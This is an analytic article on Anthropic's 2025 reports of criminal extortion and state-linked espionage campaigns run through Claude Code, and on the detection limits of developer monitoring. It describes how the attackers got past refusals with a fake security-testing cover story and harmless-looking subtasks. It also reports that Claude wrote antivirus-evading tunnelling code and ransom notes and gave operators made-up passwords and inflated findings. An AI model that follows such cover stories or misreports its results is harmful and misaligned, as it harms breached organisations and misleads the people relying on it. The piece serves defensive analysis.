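# The 2025 extortion and espionage campaigns run through Claude Code, and what developer monitoring caught

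## What is an agentic coding tool, and what can its developer see of its use?

In August and November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed that outsiders had used Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. The August report, *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless paid. Anthropic labelled this operation GTG-2002 and said it may have hit at least 17 organisations. The November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes spying on roughly 30 targets by a group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. Both accounts rest mainly on what Anthropic could see of the use of its own service, and that depends on how the tool works.

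### The agent loop

An agentic coding tool is an AI system that writes and runs code, uses other software and works through many steps towards a goal with little human input. An ordinary chat assistant only returns text, which a person has to copy and apply.

Claude Code has two parts. One is the language model, Claude, which runs on remote servers and takes in and produces text. The other, which Anthropic calls the harness, is a program on the user's computer that gives the model access to files, a command line and other tools.

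When a programmer asks the tool to fix some failing tests, the harness sends the request to the model, which might respond with a command to run the test suite. The harness runs the command on the programmer's machine and sends the output back to the model along with the conversation so far. The model reads the error messages and proposes the next step, perhaps a search for the faulty file, then an edit, then another run of the tests. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another command. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the model can chain dozens of actions and change course as results come in. The harness can run any command the user could run from the same terminal.

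In this arrangement, the model outputs text and the harness acts on it, so the model never touches the user's disk or network directly. Anthropic also offers a version that runs commands on virtual machines the company manages, but the 2025 attackers ran commands on their own security-testing systems, so the local arrangement is the relevant one here.

The user decides how often the harness pauses for permission. In manual mode, the user must approve every file edit and shell command. In the default mode of recent versions, a separate automated check reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. These settings mainly protect users from unwanted actions by the agent, and an intruder who wants the commands to run can approve them all.

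Each Claude Code session starts without any memory of earlier conversations, so users can keep instructions in a file, CLAUDE.md, which the tool loads every time. Programmers use the file for their coding rules, but the extortionist used it for a cover story and his preferred methods. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an agent to outside software such as a database or a web browser. The espionage group used it to connect ordinary security-testing programs. A sub-agent handles one part of a job in a separate working memory and returns a summary, so it may receive its own assignment but very little information about the purpose behind it.

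### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists have names for the steps of breaking into a network. During reconnaissance, the attacker finds out which machines a target exposes to the internet and what software they run. Entry means getting onto one of those machines, through a flaw in the software or with a stolen password. In credential theft, the attacker collects the passwords and digital keys that the machine holds. Lateral movement means using these to log in to other machines on the same network until the attacker reaches the ones that hold valuable data. Exfiltration is copying that data out. In data extortion, the attacker also demands payment and threatens to publish or sell what was taken. This doesn't require locking the victim's systems.

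MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of such steps, is much finer, dividing attacks into 14 tactics and hundreds of techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used it to sort the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the accounts had sought help developing attack tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used the model for lateral movement. Most abusers seem to use the model to prepare attacks, so the two campaigns of 2025, in which the agent worked inside victims' networks, appear unusual. But the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, and an attacker who prepared with Claude and then moved through the network by hand would count as someone who only prepared.

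Four in five of these accounts had misused Claude Code. Guru and colleagues found that accounts that used only the chat interface had about the same risk scores as those that used the coding tool, so the choice of tool is a weak indicator of how dangerous a user is.

### What reaches the developer's servers

Everything the model reads must be sent to the servers where it runs. Anthropic's *Data usage* confirms that Claude Code sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network. In a local session, the developer therefore receives the user's instructions, the standing instruction file, every command the model proposes, and the output that the harness returns. So if an intruder has the agent open a stolen payroll file and sort it, the file's contents pass through the developer's servers too.

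According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the developer also holds account details apart from the conversations, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing data. Users can give false information, but details that recur may help link several accounts to one person. Claude Code also sends technical measurements, such as response times and usage patterns, but these contain no code or file paths, and users can switch them off. An investigator therefore depends mostly on the conversation itself.

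Much of an attack leaves no record on the developer's servers. The developer does not see commands that the attacker types by hand, or programs that run without the model. For example, the model may write a scanning script in one exchange, and the script can then work through thousands of addresses on its own. The servers receive only the results that someone brings back to the model.

The developer also can't see the victim's network, apart from what the commands print. It cannot tell from its logs whether the victim's alarms went off or whether another team has since entered the network. Even a claim of success in the logs may be false. Anthropic reported that in the espionage campaign Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that did not work.

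Anthropic could read ransom notes that Claude had drafted. It could not see what happened outside Claude, including the criminals' conversations with each other and with their victims, bitcoin transfers, and work that the attackers gave to another company's model. Claude Code keeps a plain-text transcript of every session for 30 days, unless the user changes the setting, but stores it on the user's own disk.

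Some customers use Claude through a cloud provider instead of directly through Anthropic. Anthropic names the cloud provider as the processor of the data on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Google Cloud's service that Google manages.

### The layers of protection, and when each one acts

Anthropic can prevent a command only before the model's response reaches the user's machine. After that, the harness can run the command, and Anthropic cannot undo it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's defences in August 2025, the month of the extortion report. Some of them act before the response reaches the user's machine and others act afterwards.

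The first safeguard is the model's own refusal. Anthropic trains Claude to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. A refusal takes effect before any command runs, because the model never proposes one. But the model can only judge the text it is given, and the attacker writes much of that text. Both of the 2025 attackers, for example, claimed to be doing legitimate security testing.

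Classifiers run alongside the model and score the traffic for signs of prohibited use. Anthropic's are versions of Claude with special prompts or additional training. If a classifier detects, say, an attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's answer. In what Anthropic then called a narrow set of cases, it could stop the answer altogether. Both measures take effect before the command runs, but if a classifier only flags the account for later attention, the command still runs.

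The loop gives classifiers repeated chances to detect misuse, because the output of each command returns to the servers with the next request. But if they block the tenth step, the first nine have already run. The classifiers' sensitivity is also limited, because they have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes) with little computing power and without obstructing innocent users. Anthropic has since extended its blocking. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, which covers two of its model families, describes default blocks on ransomware development and mass data exfiltration, as well as on riskier work that defenders also do, such as exploiting software flaws.

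Review after the fact looks for patterns that no single exchange reveals. To detect cyber misuse, Anthropic mainly uses hierarchical summarisation, in which one automated pass summarises individual interactions and a second analyses the summaries together to identify what an account has been doing. A request to test a password looks like routine administration unless it is seen alongside several hundred others against unrelated organisations. The commands have already run by the time the second pass has enough material to show this pattern.

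The threat-intelligence team also investigates afterwards, looking for abuse that the automated systems may have missed. It compares odd signs, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with normal use, checks other security researchers' reports against Anthropic's own data, and watches the forums where hackers talk. An investigation can begin with a tip from outside, which none of the automated layers can use on their own.

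Account bans come last, and they enforce the company's usage policy. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* added a section that prohibits malicious attacks on computers and networks but still allows people to look for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. A ban comes after the commands that prompted it, but it stops the account from sending the model any more. It does not take back stolen passwords or delete scripts that the model has already written. A banned user may also try to open another account, which Anthropic says it has separate defences against.

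So only refusals and real-time classifiers can stop a command before it runs, and the layers best suited to recognising a whole campaign analyse commands that have already run. That delay matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent can run a great many commands between a first warning and a ban. At the peak of the espionage campaign, Anthropic recorded several operations per second. Anthropic's 2025 description of its safeguards gives no figures for how often or how quickly each layer catches an abuser.

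### How long the data lasts

The slower layers need stored conversations. The retention periods below are for Claude Code and come from Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, mainly *Data usage*, *Zero data retention* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

| Type of customer or session | How long Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs |
|---|---|
| Consumer plan, user allows training on the data | Up to 5 years |
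| Consumer plan, user declines | 30 days |
| Commercial customer on standard terms | 30 days |
| Commercial customer with zero data retention | No storage after the response returns |
| Commercial customer using a "covered" (most capable) model | 30 days, with some exemptions |
| Any session flagged for a policy violation | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic's documentation is not quite consistent about how long it keeps commercial customers' conversations. In one place, Anthropic states that it does not keep them by default, except for covered models, but in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* it promises to delete them within 30 days. Thirty days is probably best read as a maximum. For ordinary commercial and consumer customers, Anthropic may also keep the classifier scores from a flagged conversation for up to seven years. Consumers can delete their chats, and Anthropic promises in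 *How long do you store my data?* that deleted chats are removed from its systems within 30 days, except for flagged material.

Zero data retention is for organisations with strict confidentiality duties. Anthropic must approve each organisation, and consumer plans are not eligible. Real-time monitoring still works because the servers must process each request to answer it. Most of the material is unavailable for later review unless something is flagged at the time, which triggers the two-year exception. The arrangement does not cover developers who log in with personal accounts, even if their company has it.

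Anthropic later decided this was too little for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required 30 days' retention for those it designates as covered models, on every platform that offers them. It said that espionage and data-extortion campaigns, the two kinds it had reported in 2025, "only surface" when classifiers can look across many requests. The company has an interest in justifying a rule that some customers disliked, but the argument follows from how the loop works, because an attacker can spread a campaign over many sessions and accounts, and a check that keeps no record of earlier exchanges cannot connect them. By default, no employee can read what Anthropic retains from these customers. A small group of approved reviewers can read it when, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and every access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter.

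The requirement already has exceptions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme under which large customers will store the data themselves while Anthropic's automated systems monitor it. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention on some covered models. The scheme was not yet generally available as of 6 October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

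These rules were in force in late 2026, and the attackers of 2025 used the service before the requirement for covered models existed. If an operation on a standard commercial account ran for more than a month without being flagged, the records of its earliest activity could be deleted while it was still running. Anthropic did not state in either of its 2025 reports what kind of accounts the attackers held, so outsiders cannot tell how far back its logs on them went.

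## What happened in the extortion campaign of summer 2025?

The criminal behind GTG-2002 used Claude Code to get into organisations' networks, copy their data and draft demands for money. Anthropic wrote in its August report that the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations "in just the last month". They were in more than one country and included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator did not lock the victims' systems, so backups, which often help ransomware victims recover, were no protection.

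The figure of 17 organisations is uncertain. Anthropic wrote in its report that they were "potentially" affected, and described them as targeted in a shorter announcement released with it (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic did not state in either text how many of the 17 lost data or how many received a ransom note. The period the figure covers is also unclear. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted over three months. The figure is consistent with that if all 17 date from the last of those months, but then there is no count for the earlier ones.

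### The standing instruction file

The operator's own contribution is clearest in CLAUDE.md, the standing instruction file. It contained a cover story that the operator was testing network security under official support contracts. Claude Code loads the file in every session, so the operator did not have to persuade Claude again each time. The file also contained detailed attack methods and rules for ranking targets.

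According to Anthropic, the methods let Claude attack each victim in much the same way while adapting to differences in how organisations had built and defended their networks. But Anthropic also called the file merely a guide to the operator's preferences. It wrote that Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. In the shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude "was allowed" to make these decisions. That is probably the better description, since the operator could have overruled any of them but left them to Claude.

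Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, made up largely of bracketed summaries. This was a sensible precaution, because the real file might help other criminals. But outsiders cannot judge how much expertise the real file contained, or whether the operator wrote it from experience, copied it from public guides or had Claude draft it.

Anthropic called this way of working "vibe hacking". The name comes from "vibe coding", as the news programme Texas Standard noted. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined that phrase in February 2025 for building software by telling a model what to build and never looking at the code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes vibe hacking as giving an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and letting it explore the network, write and run scripts, and keep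 trying until the job is done. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminals' online forums, call the term misleading because most of what the model does in such cases is fairly basic programming. The term also fits this operator imperfectly, because the operator gave the agent detailed attack methods rather than leaving everything to it.

### From scanning to ransom notes

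Anthropic divided the operation into five phases and described what the AI did in each, but gave no such breakdown for the human operator. Details of the operator's role come from scattered remarks, some of them in the November report on the espionage campaign, where Anthropic referred back to this case.

In the first phase, Claude Code searched for ways in by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to log in to an organisation's network from outside. It also wrote programs that gathered information about exposed systems and sorted it by country and type of technology. Anthropic described the targeting as opportunistic, so the victims may have had little in common apart from a weakness found by a scan. The operator set the priorities in the instruction file.

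It is less clear who provided the initial access. In November, Anthropic wrote that the actor "began intrusions with compromised VPNs", and in one of the August report's simulated examples, the operator gives Claude access details. Claude's scans may have found some of these entry points, and the operator may have obtained others elsewhere.

Once inside a network, Claude Code mapped it, identified the most important machines, such as database servers and those that control user accounts, and collected several sets of credentials. Anthropic described its role in this second phase as "direct operational support", including guidance on gaining higher privileges and on lateral movement. That description doesn't specify how often the operator stepped in. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, was more emphatic. He told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation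 end-to-end", as quoted in OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. In November, however, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations".

Both descriptions can be true if Claude was involved in every phase while a person directed it. The November description is probably more reliable about how independently Claude worked, because by then Anthropic could compare this operation with a more autonomous one, although it also had a reason to emphasize the difference.

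In the third phase, Claude Code worked on malicious software. It altered an existing program for tunnelling traffic through a network so that Windows' built-in antivirus software would not recognise it, then wrote new code to do a similar job. When the first attempts at evasion failed, it came up with others. The process was the same as when a programmer has Claude Code fix failing tests, except that the failure was a blocked program. The operator chose at least one of the aims, which was to make harmful programs look like ordinary Microsoft tools.

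In the fourth phase, Claude Code extracted data from victims including a defence contractor, several healthcare providers and a financial institution. The stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by ITAR, the American rules on exporting military technology. Claude organised thousands of individual records so that the operator could make money from them. Anthropic said Claude decided which data to take, but the operator had set the general aim. A simulated summary of the operator's requests includes confidential records, credentials and the computers of an organisation's leaders.

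In the last phase, extortion, Claude analysed the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand. It then wrote ransom notes that gave exact financial figures and employee counts, with threats based on the regulations of each victim's industry. The notes appeared on the victims' machines at startup. They set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased in steps, and gave each victim a separate contact address. Anthropic reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but wrote elsewhere in the same report that they occasionally exceeded $500,000.

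Claude also drew up "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from the same theft. The operator could blackmail the organisation, sell its data to other criminals, or target the individuals whose details were in the files. The operator presumably chose among these options and could change the sums, but Anthropic did not report which options the operator pursued or whether any of Claude's figures were changed before a note was sent.

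### Payments, identity and arrests

Anthropic did not report whether any victim paid. It may not know, since a Bitcoin transfer would not appear in its logs. Gizmodo wrote at the time that it was unclear how many organisations had paid, or how much.

The demands are a poor guide to what the operator earned. In a larger extortion scheme in 2024, Connor Moucka and his co-conspirators stole data from at least 165 customers of the cloud provider Snowflake and made just over $2.5 million in ransoms, according to US Justice Department figures reported in KrebsOnSecurity's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). That averages about $15,000 per victim, and many may have paid nothing.

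Anthropic also did not name the operator, whom Klein described only as an individual hacker who appeared to be outside the United States. One of the simulated examples includes a request to communicate in Russian, but that is a weak clue because people speak Russian in many countries and anyone can ask a model to use it.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and gave the authorities technical indicators of the attack. As of early October 2026, no arrest, attacker's name or confirmed ransom payment appears to have become public.

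### One operator and the work of a team

Anthropic concluded from this case that "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team" with help from AI. Klein limited the claim to people who are already sophisticated actors, telling The Verge that one of them with an agent can now do what might otherwise have required a team of such people.

The range of work in the report gives the claim some support. The campaign involved finding weak systems, breaking in, adapting malware, reading the stolen files and writing the threats, jobs that criminals often divide among themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe a market in which some groups specialise in getting into systems and others rent out networks of infected computers. In GTG-2002, a single tool did a large part of the work at every stage, against many organisations within a few weeks. Time savings are easiest to believe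 for sorting the data and writing the threats, because a person takes a long time to go through thousands of unfamiliar files and a language model can do it quickly.

But Anthropic did not explain how it knew that only one person was involved. The campaign used more than one account, and a developer cannot tell from prompts alone how many people wrote them, or whether the operator had partners who never used Claude. OODA Loop's brief even refers to a "cybercrime ring".

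The case is also weak evidence for another claim in the report, that AI lets people with few technical skills carry out complex attacks. Anthropic itself called this criminal sophisticated, and the instruction file already contained detailed methods. The agent may have saved a capable person a lot of work but been unable to do the same for a beginner.

To show that one person did the work of a team, Anthropic would need to estimate what that person could have done without the agent. It later used the term "uplift" for how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it, measured by speed, scale and depth. For GTG-2002, it published only what the attacker did with AI. The comparison figure would have to come from criminals of similar skill who attacked similar organisations over a similar period without AI, with the same definition of a victim and some record of the hours they worked.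 Those criminals should also have the usual ready-made scripts and services. Most cybercrime already relies on these, as Hughes and colleagues point out, so a criminal without AI still has plenty of automation.

Two cases from before the campaign give a rough idea of what people could already do. The Record's *Hacker behind over 90 high-profile data leaks worldwide arrested in Thailand* (2025) reports that in February 2025 police in Bangkok arrested a 39-year-old man whose activities had led to more than 90 data leaks worldwide. The security firm Group-IB, which helped police find him, traced his aliases back to 2020. He broke in, copied the data, demanded money and, if a company refused, sold the data or exposed the theft. So one person could already run every stage of a data-extortion business, though he averaged fewer than two leaks a month, while GTG-2002 targeted 17 organisations in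 about a month.

The Snowflake thefts suggest that attackers could hit many victims without Claude Code. Moucka's group used stolen login details to hit at least 165 victims between February and October 2024, about 18 a month, before Anthropic had released Claude Code.

Neither comparison is exact. The Bangkok figure counts leaks, while the GTG-2002 figure counts organisations that may have been affected, some of which may have lost nothing. Moucka had accomplices, and his victims all used the same cloud platform, through accounts that did not require a second proof of identity at login, so a method that worked on one could work on the next. GTG-2002's victims had separate networks, which should have taken more work. Still, the two cases show that neither the number of victims nor one person running every stage is enough to establish the claim.

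Controlled comparisons would be better evidence, but they are scarce and small. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one person with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience, who used an AI hacking framework to solve four of five tasks from a security competition. The novice was compared with human competitors, though for two of the tasks there were only four competitors. This is some evidence that AI can help a technically educated newcomer with contest puzzles, but that situation is very different from an experienced criminal working inside a hospital's network.

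Evidence from the wider criminal world gives more reason for caution. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels and found little sign that AI was disrupting the technical side of cybercrime. Coding assistants mostly helped people who already had skills, and beginners got more out of ready-made scripts. The researchers warn against relying on "eye-catching individual case studies", which may show someone trying out a new tool that never causes harm at scale. But their study concerns the ordinary criminal underground, and a skilled person who works alone has little reason to discuss a successful method on a forum, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's account. Their finding that the benefits go mainly to skilled users is also close to what Klein said.

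Anthropic could have answered part of the question from its own conversation records. In November it published an estimate of how people and the model divided the work in the espionage campaign, but it gave no such estimate for GTG-2002.

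## What happened in the espionage campaign of September 2025?

In September 2025, the month after it reported the extortion case, Anthropic detected a second operation running through Claude Code. The group behind it, GTG-1002, sought information from large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state but published only part of its evidence. It believed the operation was the first documented cyberattack that ran largely "without human intervention at scale". People still did a good deal of the work, much of it before the first attack began.

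### A framework built around Claude Code

The operators first built a framework, a program that ran Claude Code for them, rather than giving Claude instructions one at a time as a programmer might. Klein said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building it was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human labour. The operators also had to connect Claude to outside security programs, which takes planning and coding skill. With the framework built, an operator could enter a target and click a button to start.

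According to Anthropic, the framework used Claude to coordinate each attack, breaking it into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents, such as looking for weaknesses, checking whether a stolen password worked or copying data. The software around them recorded how far each attack had got, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of separate sessions. An attack could therefore continue for several days without anyone having to work out where it had stopped, and several attacks could run at once.

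It is not clear how much of the planning Claude did. In the full report, Claude breaks the attacks into tasks, but in Anthropic's shorter summary the attackers do this. The difference matters because a model that plans a campaign is more autonomous than one that works through phases programmers laid out. Most likely, people fixed the order of the phases and Claude worked out the steps within each one.

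The operators posed as security testers and split the work into tasks that looked innocuous one at a time, and Claude carried them out.

### The three approvals

The operators kept three decisions for themselves. They approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation (using a weakness to break in), authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep.

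These interventions were short. In The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), Klein described people telling Claude to continue or stop, or asking whether it was sure about something that didn't look right. Anthropic estimated that there were "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign. This fits the three kinds of approval if the operators gave some more than once, or if the count includes choosing the target. Anthropic also estimated that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort and that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but critics have questioned this split.

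Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, thought Claude needed these approvals. In December 2025 he testified at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), and listed the need for a human at various decision points among the campaign's "critical limitations". But spies have reasons to make such decisions themselves, whatever the model can do. For example, a break-in may alert the victim, and a state agency may not want software to decide whether to take that risk. The approvals alone are therefore weak evidence of how far Claude could have got unsupervised, and the mistakes it made are better evidence.

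### From target to stolen database

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets, and Claude did very little.

In the second phase, reconnaissance, Claude examined several targets at once and kept the information about each one separate. It catalogued hundreds of services and points of access without detailed guidance. In one of the few successful intrusions, it also mapped the victim's internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems.

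The third phase was finding a weakness and exploiting it. Anthropic gave a timed example in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude scanned the target, found a flaw, researched how to exploit it, wrote and tested code to do so, and produced a report. The operator read the report and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and began to explore the internal systems.

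This approval came later than the phrase "moving to exploitation" suggests. Claude asked for it only after using the target's responses to confirm that the code would work, so the operator was deciding whether to go beyond that test. The system's owner would probably regard the test itself as an attack.

Klein also told CyberScoop about an earlier check, in which a person reviewed Claude's list of the systems it had found before Claude started testing them. Anthropic's timed example does not include this pause. The procedure may have differed between targets, or the example may leave out smaller checks, in which case the two to ten minutes understate the operator's work.

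In the fourth phase, Claude collected credentials inside the network, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. Anthropic describes the human role in this phase in two slightly different ways. In its overview, it says people authorised the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In its account of the phase, it says they reviewed the credentials and needed to authorise access only for particularly sensitive systems. Perhaps they gave general permission at the start and separate permission for the systems where a mistake would do the most damage.

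Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. In Anthropic's second timed example, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. Claude logged in with stolen credentials, worked out how the database was organised, extracted account details and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It created an account so the group could return. It then downloaded the results, sorted them by their value as intelligence and wrote a summary. The operator then read the findings and approved the final targets for exfiltration.

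By then, some of the data had almost certainly left the victim's network. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Code as running on a machine set up for security testing, so anything Claude read had to reach that machine first. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on the campaign instead treats the collection of files on local systems as preparation for exfiltration. The operator could still decide what the group would keep or copy in bulk, but it was too late to stop anyone outside the network from seeing the material Claude had sorted.

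The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials and data it had collected, and the progress of each attack, so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed other teams its continuing access to victims' networks once it had the intelligence it wanted. If so, banning the Claude accounts would not have removed the intruders.

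### What the timings say about labour

If the operator's shorter time in each example is matched with Claude's shorter time, and the longer with the longer, the operator spent between three and six minutes for every 100 minutes that Claude worked. This is lower than Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20% for the human share of the total effort, perhaps because that estimate also covers starting each campaign and other reviews. Anthropic did not say how it chose the two examples or whether their times were typical, and the times leave out the work of building the framework.

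An operator who has to review an attack for only ten minutes every few hours can use the gaps to supervise others, and the framework ran several attacks in parallel. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar figure.

That is an estimate of the labour Claude replaced. Anthropic refers to operators in the plural and to handovers between them, so the estimate does not mean that one person ran the campaign. VentureBeat presented "10-15 skilled operators" as the report's description of what such campaigns used to need, but the phrase does not appear in Anthropic's report.

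Anthropic first wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person typing commands, so it shows that a program was driving Claude. It is weaker evidence of how difficult the work was, because ordinary scanning software can also work faster than a person.

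### Roughly 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic wrote that the operation had targeted roughly 30 organisations and that its investigation had "validated a handful of successful intrusions". The Wall Street Journal reported "as many as four", and VentureBeat reported four.

Some outlets reported all the targets as victims. CyberScoop began its article by saying the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) opens with "intrusions against about 30 global organizations", although it then quotes Anthropic's statement that only a small number succeeded. The MITRE ATT&CK entry could mislead readers in the same way, because it lists everything from reconnaissance to exfiltration as having taken place at approximately 30 entities.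 The entry relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent evidence of more break-ins.

Anthropic did not explain why the other attempts failed. The targets may have had good defences, Claude may have made mistakes, or the operators may have decided not to continue. Anthropic may also have banned some accounts partway through their attacks. This last possibility makes the success rate hard to interpret, since an interrupted attack shows little about what the framework could have done with more time.

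The victims remain unnamed, but Anthropic said that Claude had gained access to major technology corporations and government agencies. The company told The Wall Street Journal that the group had not breached the US government, but would not say whether the group had tried. A month later, Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security described the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". In 2026, Guru and colleagues added that the group had compromised critical infrastructure in more than one country. The original list of targets does not include critical infrastructure as a category, although some of the companies on it might qualify.

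The amount of data the group stole is also unclear. At one technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information, and elsewhere it extracted user credentials, system settings and sensitive operational data. Anthropic's summary refers to a large amount of private data but gives no figure. According to The Wall Street Journal, the hackers obtained sensitive information in only some of the successful cases.

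### False findings and ordinary tools

Claude's reports to its operators were unreliable. According to Anthropic, it invented passwords and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude might report access to an internal system when it had none, so people had to review its work.

A false password is easier to catch than a mistaken claim that a document is secret or valuable. The password fails as soon as someone tries it, and the agent loop returns the failure to the model. The claim produces no error message, so someone who knows the subject has to read the document. This would slow down espionage in particular, because its value depends on judging the material correctly.

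It isn't clear how much time the group lost to the errors. Graham testified that the operators had to validate all claimed results carefully, which reduced the benefit of using Claude. Yet in the timed examples the operator reviewed hours of work in twenty minutes or less, too little time to check much of it by hand. Either most of the claims were easy to verify, or the group did further checking that isn't in the examples. Anthropic published no error rate. CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, complained about this gap and wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's output was.

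The group relied mostly on open-source programs that legitimate security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and developed very little malware of its own. Claude wrote some code to exploit particular flaws, but Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

Guru and colleagues later compared the group with the other banned accounts in their study. They counted 30 of the catalogued attack techniques in its activity. The median account had used 16, but several accounts they considered low-risk had used more than 30. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which the researchers attributed to the group's use of an agent to link the techniques together and act on what it found. They designed the score themselves, and one of its three components is how much the model contributed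 to the harm, so a campaign that relied so heavily on Claude was likely to rank near the top. But the count of techniques does support their narrower point that the group's methods were not unusually varied.

The group's own contribution was the framework, which complicates Anthropic's conclusion that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks. Klein went further in VentureBeat, saying that work which once needed specialised skills "now requires basic prompting knowledge". This fits with what he told CyberScoop about the labour of building the system only if he meant people who use a finished framework. People who were sold or given one might need much less skill, but they would still have to recognise Claude's false findings. GTG-1002 was well resourced and built its own framework, so its campaign is not direct evidence of what beginners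 can do.

### How the two campaigns differed

Klein told CyberScoop that the September operation was "the most autonomous misuse we've seen". He said that in March 2025, attackers were copying text from a chatbot to build malware or deceptive emails, and that after Claude Code came out, they used it to write their scripts faster. The extortionist and later the espionage group had Claude Code work inside victims' networks, but they organised that work differently.

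| | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed the work | An operator, through prompts and a standing instruction file | Operators who chose the targets and gave approvals, with a framework to run the steps in between |
| How often humans intervened | No figure; "very much in the loop", according to Anthropic | Perhaps 4 to 6 decision points per campaign |
| What they wanted | Ransom payments | Intelligence, and apparently lasting access for other teams |
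| Reported scale | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Roughly 30 targets, as many as 4 confirmed intrusions |

Anthropic wrote that human involvement was "much less frequent, despite the larger scale of the attack". Less frequent involvement is plausible, because a framework that starts the next task by itself needs fewer human instructions than working from a prompt does. But nobody outside the company can say how much less frequent it was without a count for the extortion case. The attack was larger by number of targets, but it may not have been larger by number of victims, which is unknown for the extortion case.

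The operators' different aims affected what they could leave to Claude. An extortionist has to contact the victim, so being noticed matters less once he has the data, and the operator of GTG-2002 let Claude make much of the choice of data and ransom. Spies usually want to stay hidden, and a careless step could end access that they hoped to use for months. GTG-1002 let Claude run for hours at a time but kept the final decision on what to take. Claude therefore needed fewer instructions in the espionage campaign, even though it seems to have had less say over what the operation was trying to get than it did in the extortion campaign.

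## How far can the published accounts be trusted?

Almost everything publicly known about the two campaigns comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. As of early October 2026, no victim, government agency or security firm appears to have publicly confirmed what happened in either campaign. Anthropic gives enough detail for outsiders to judge whether some of its claims make sense, but almost none for others.

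| Support | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by an outside party | Nothing | Nothing |
| Stated by Anthropic with supporting detail | What Claude Code did at each stage; how the operator used the instruction file | How the framework worked; what Claude and the operators did in two timed examples; the link to China, though only in later interviews and testimony |
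| Stated by Anthropic without supporting detail | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; a single operator | Roughly 30 targets and a handful of break-ins; the 80 to 90% share of the work; the handover of access to other teams |

Anthropic wrote or chose all the examples, so their detail doesn't prove that the accounts are accurate. Most public criticism concerns the espionage report, which made larger claims than the extortion report.

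### No indicators and no named victims

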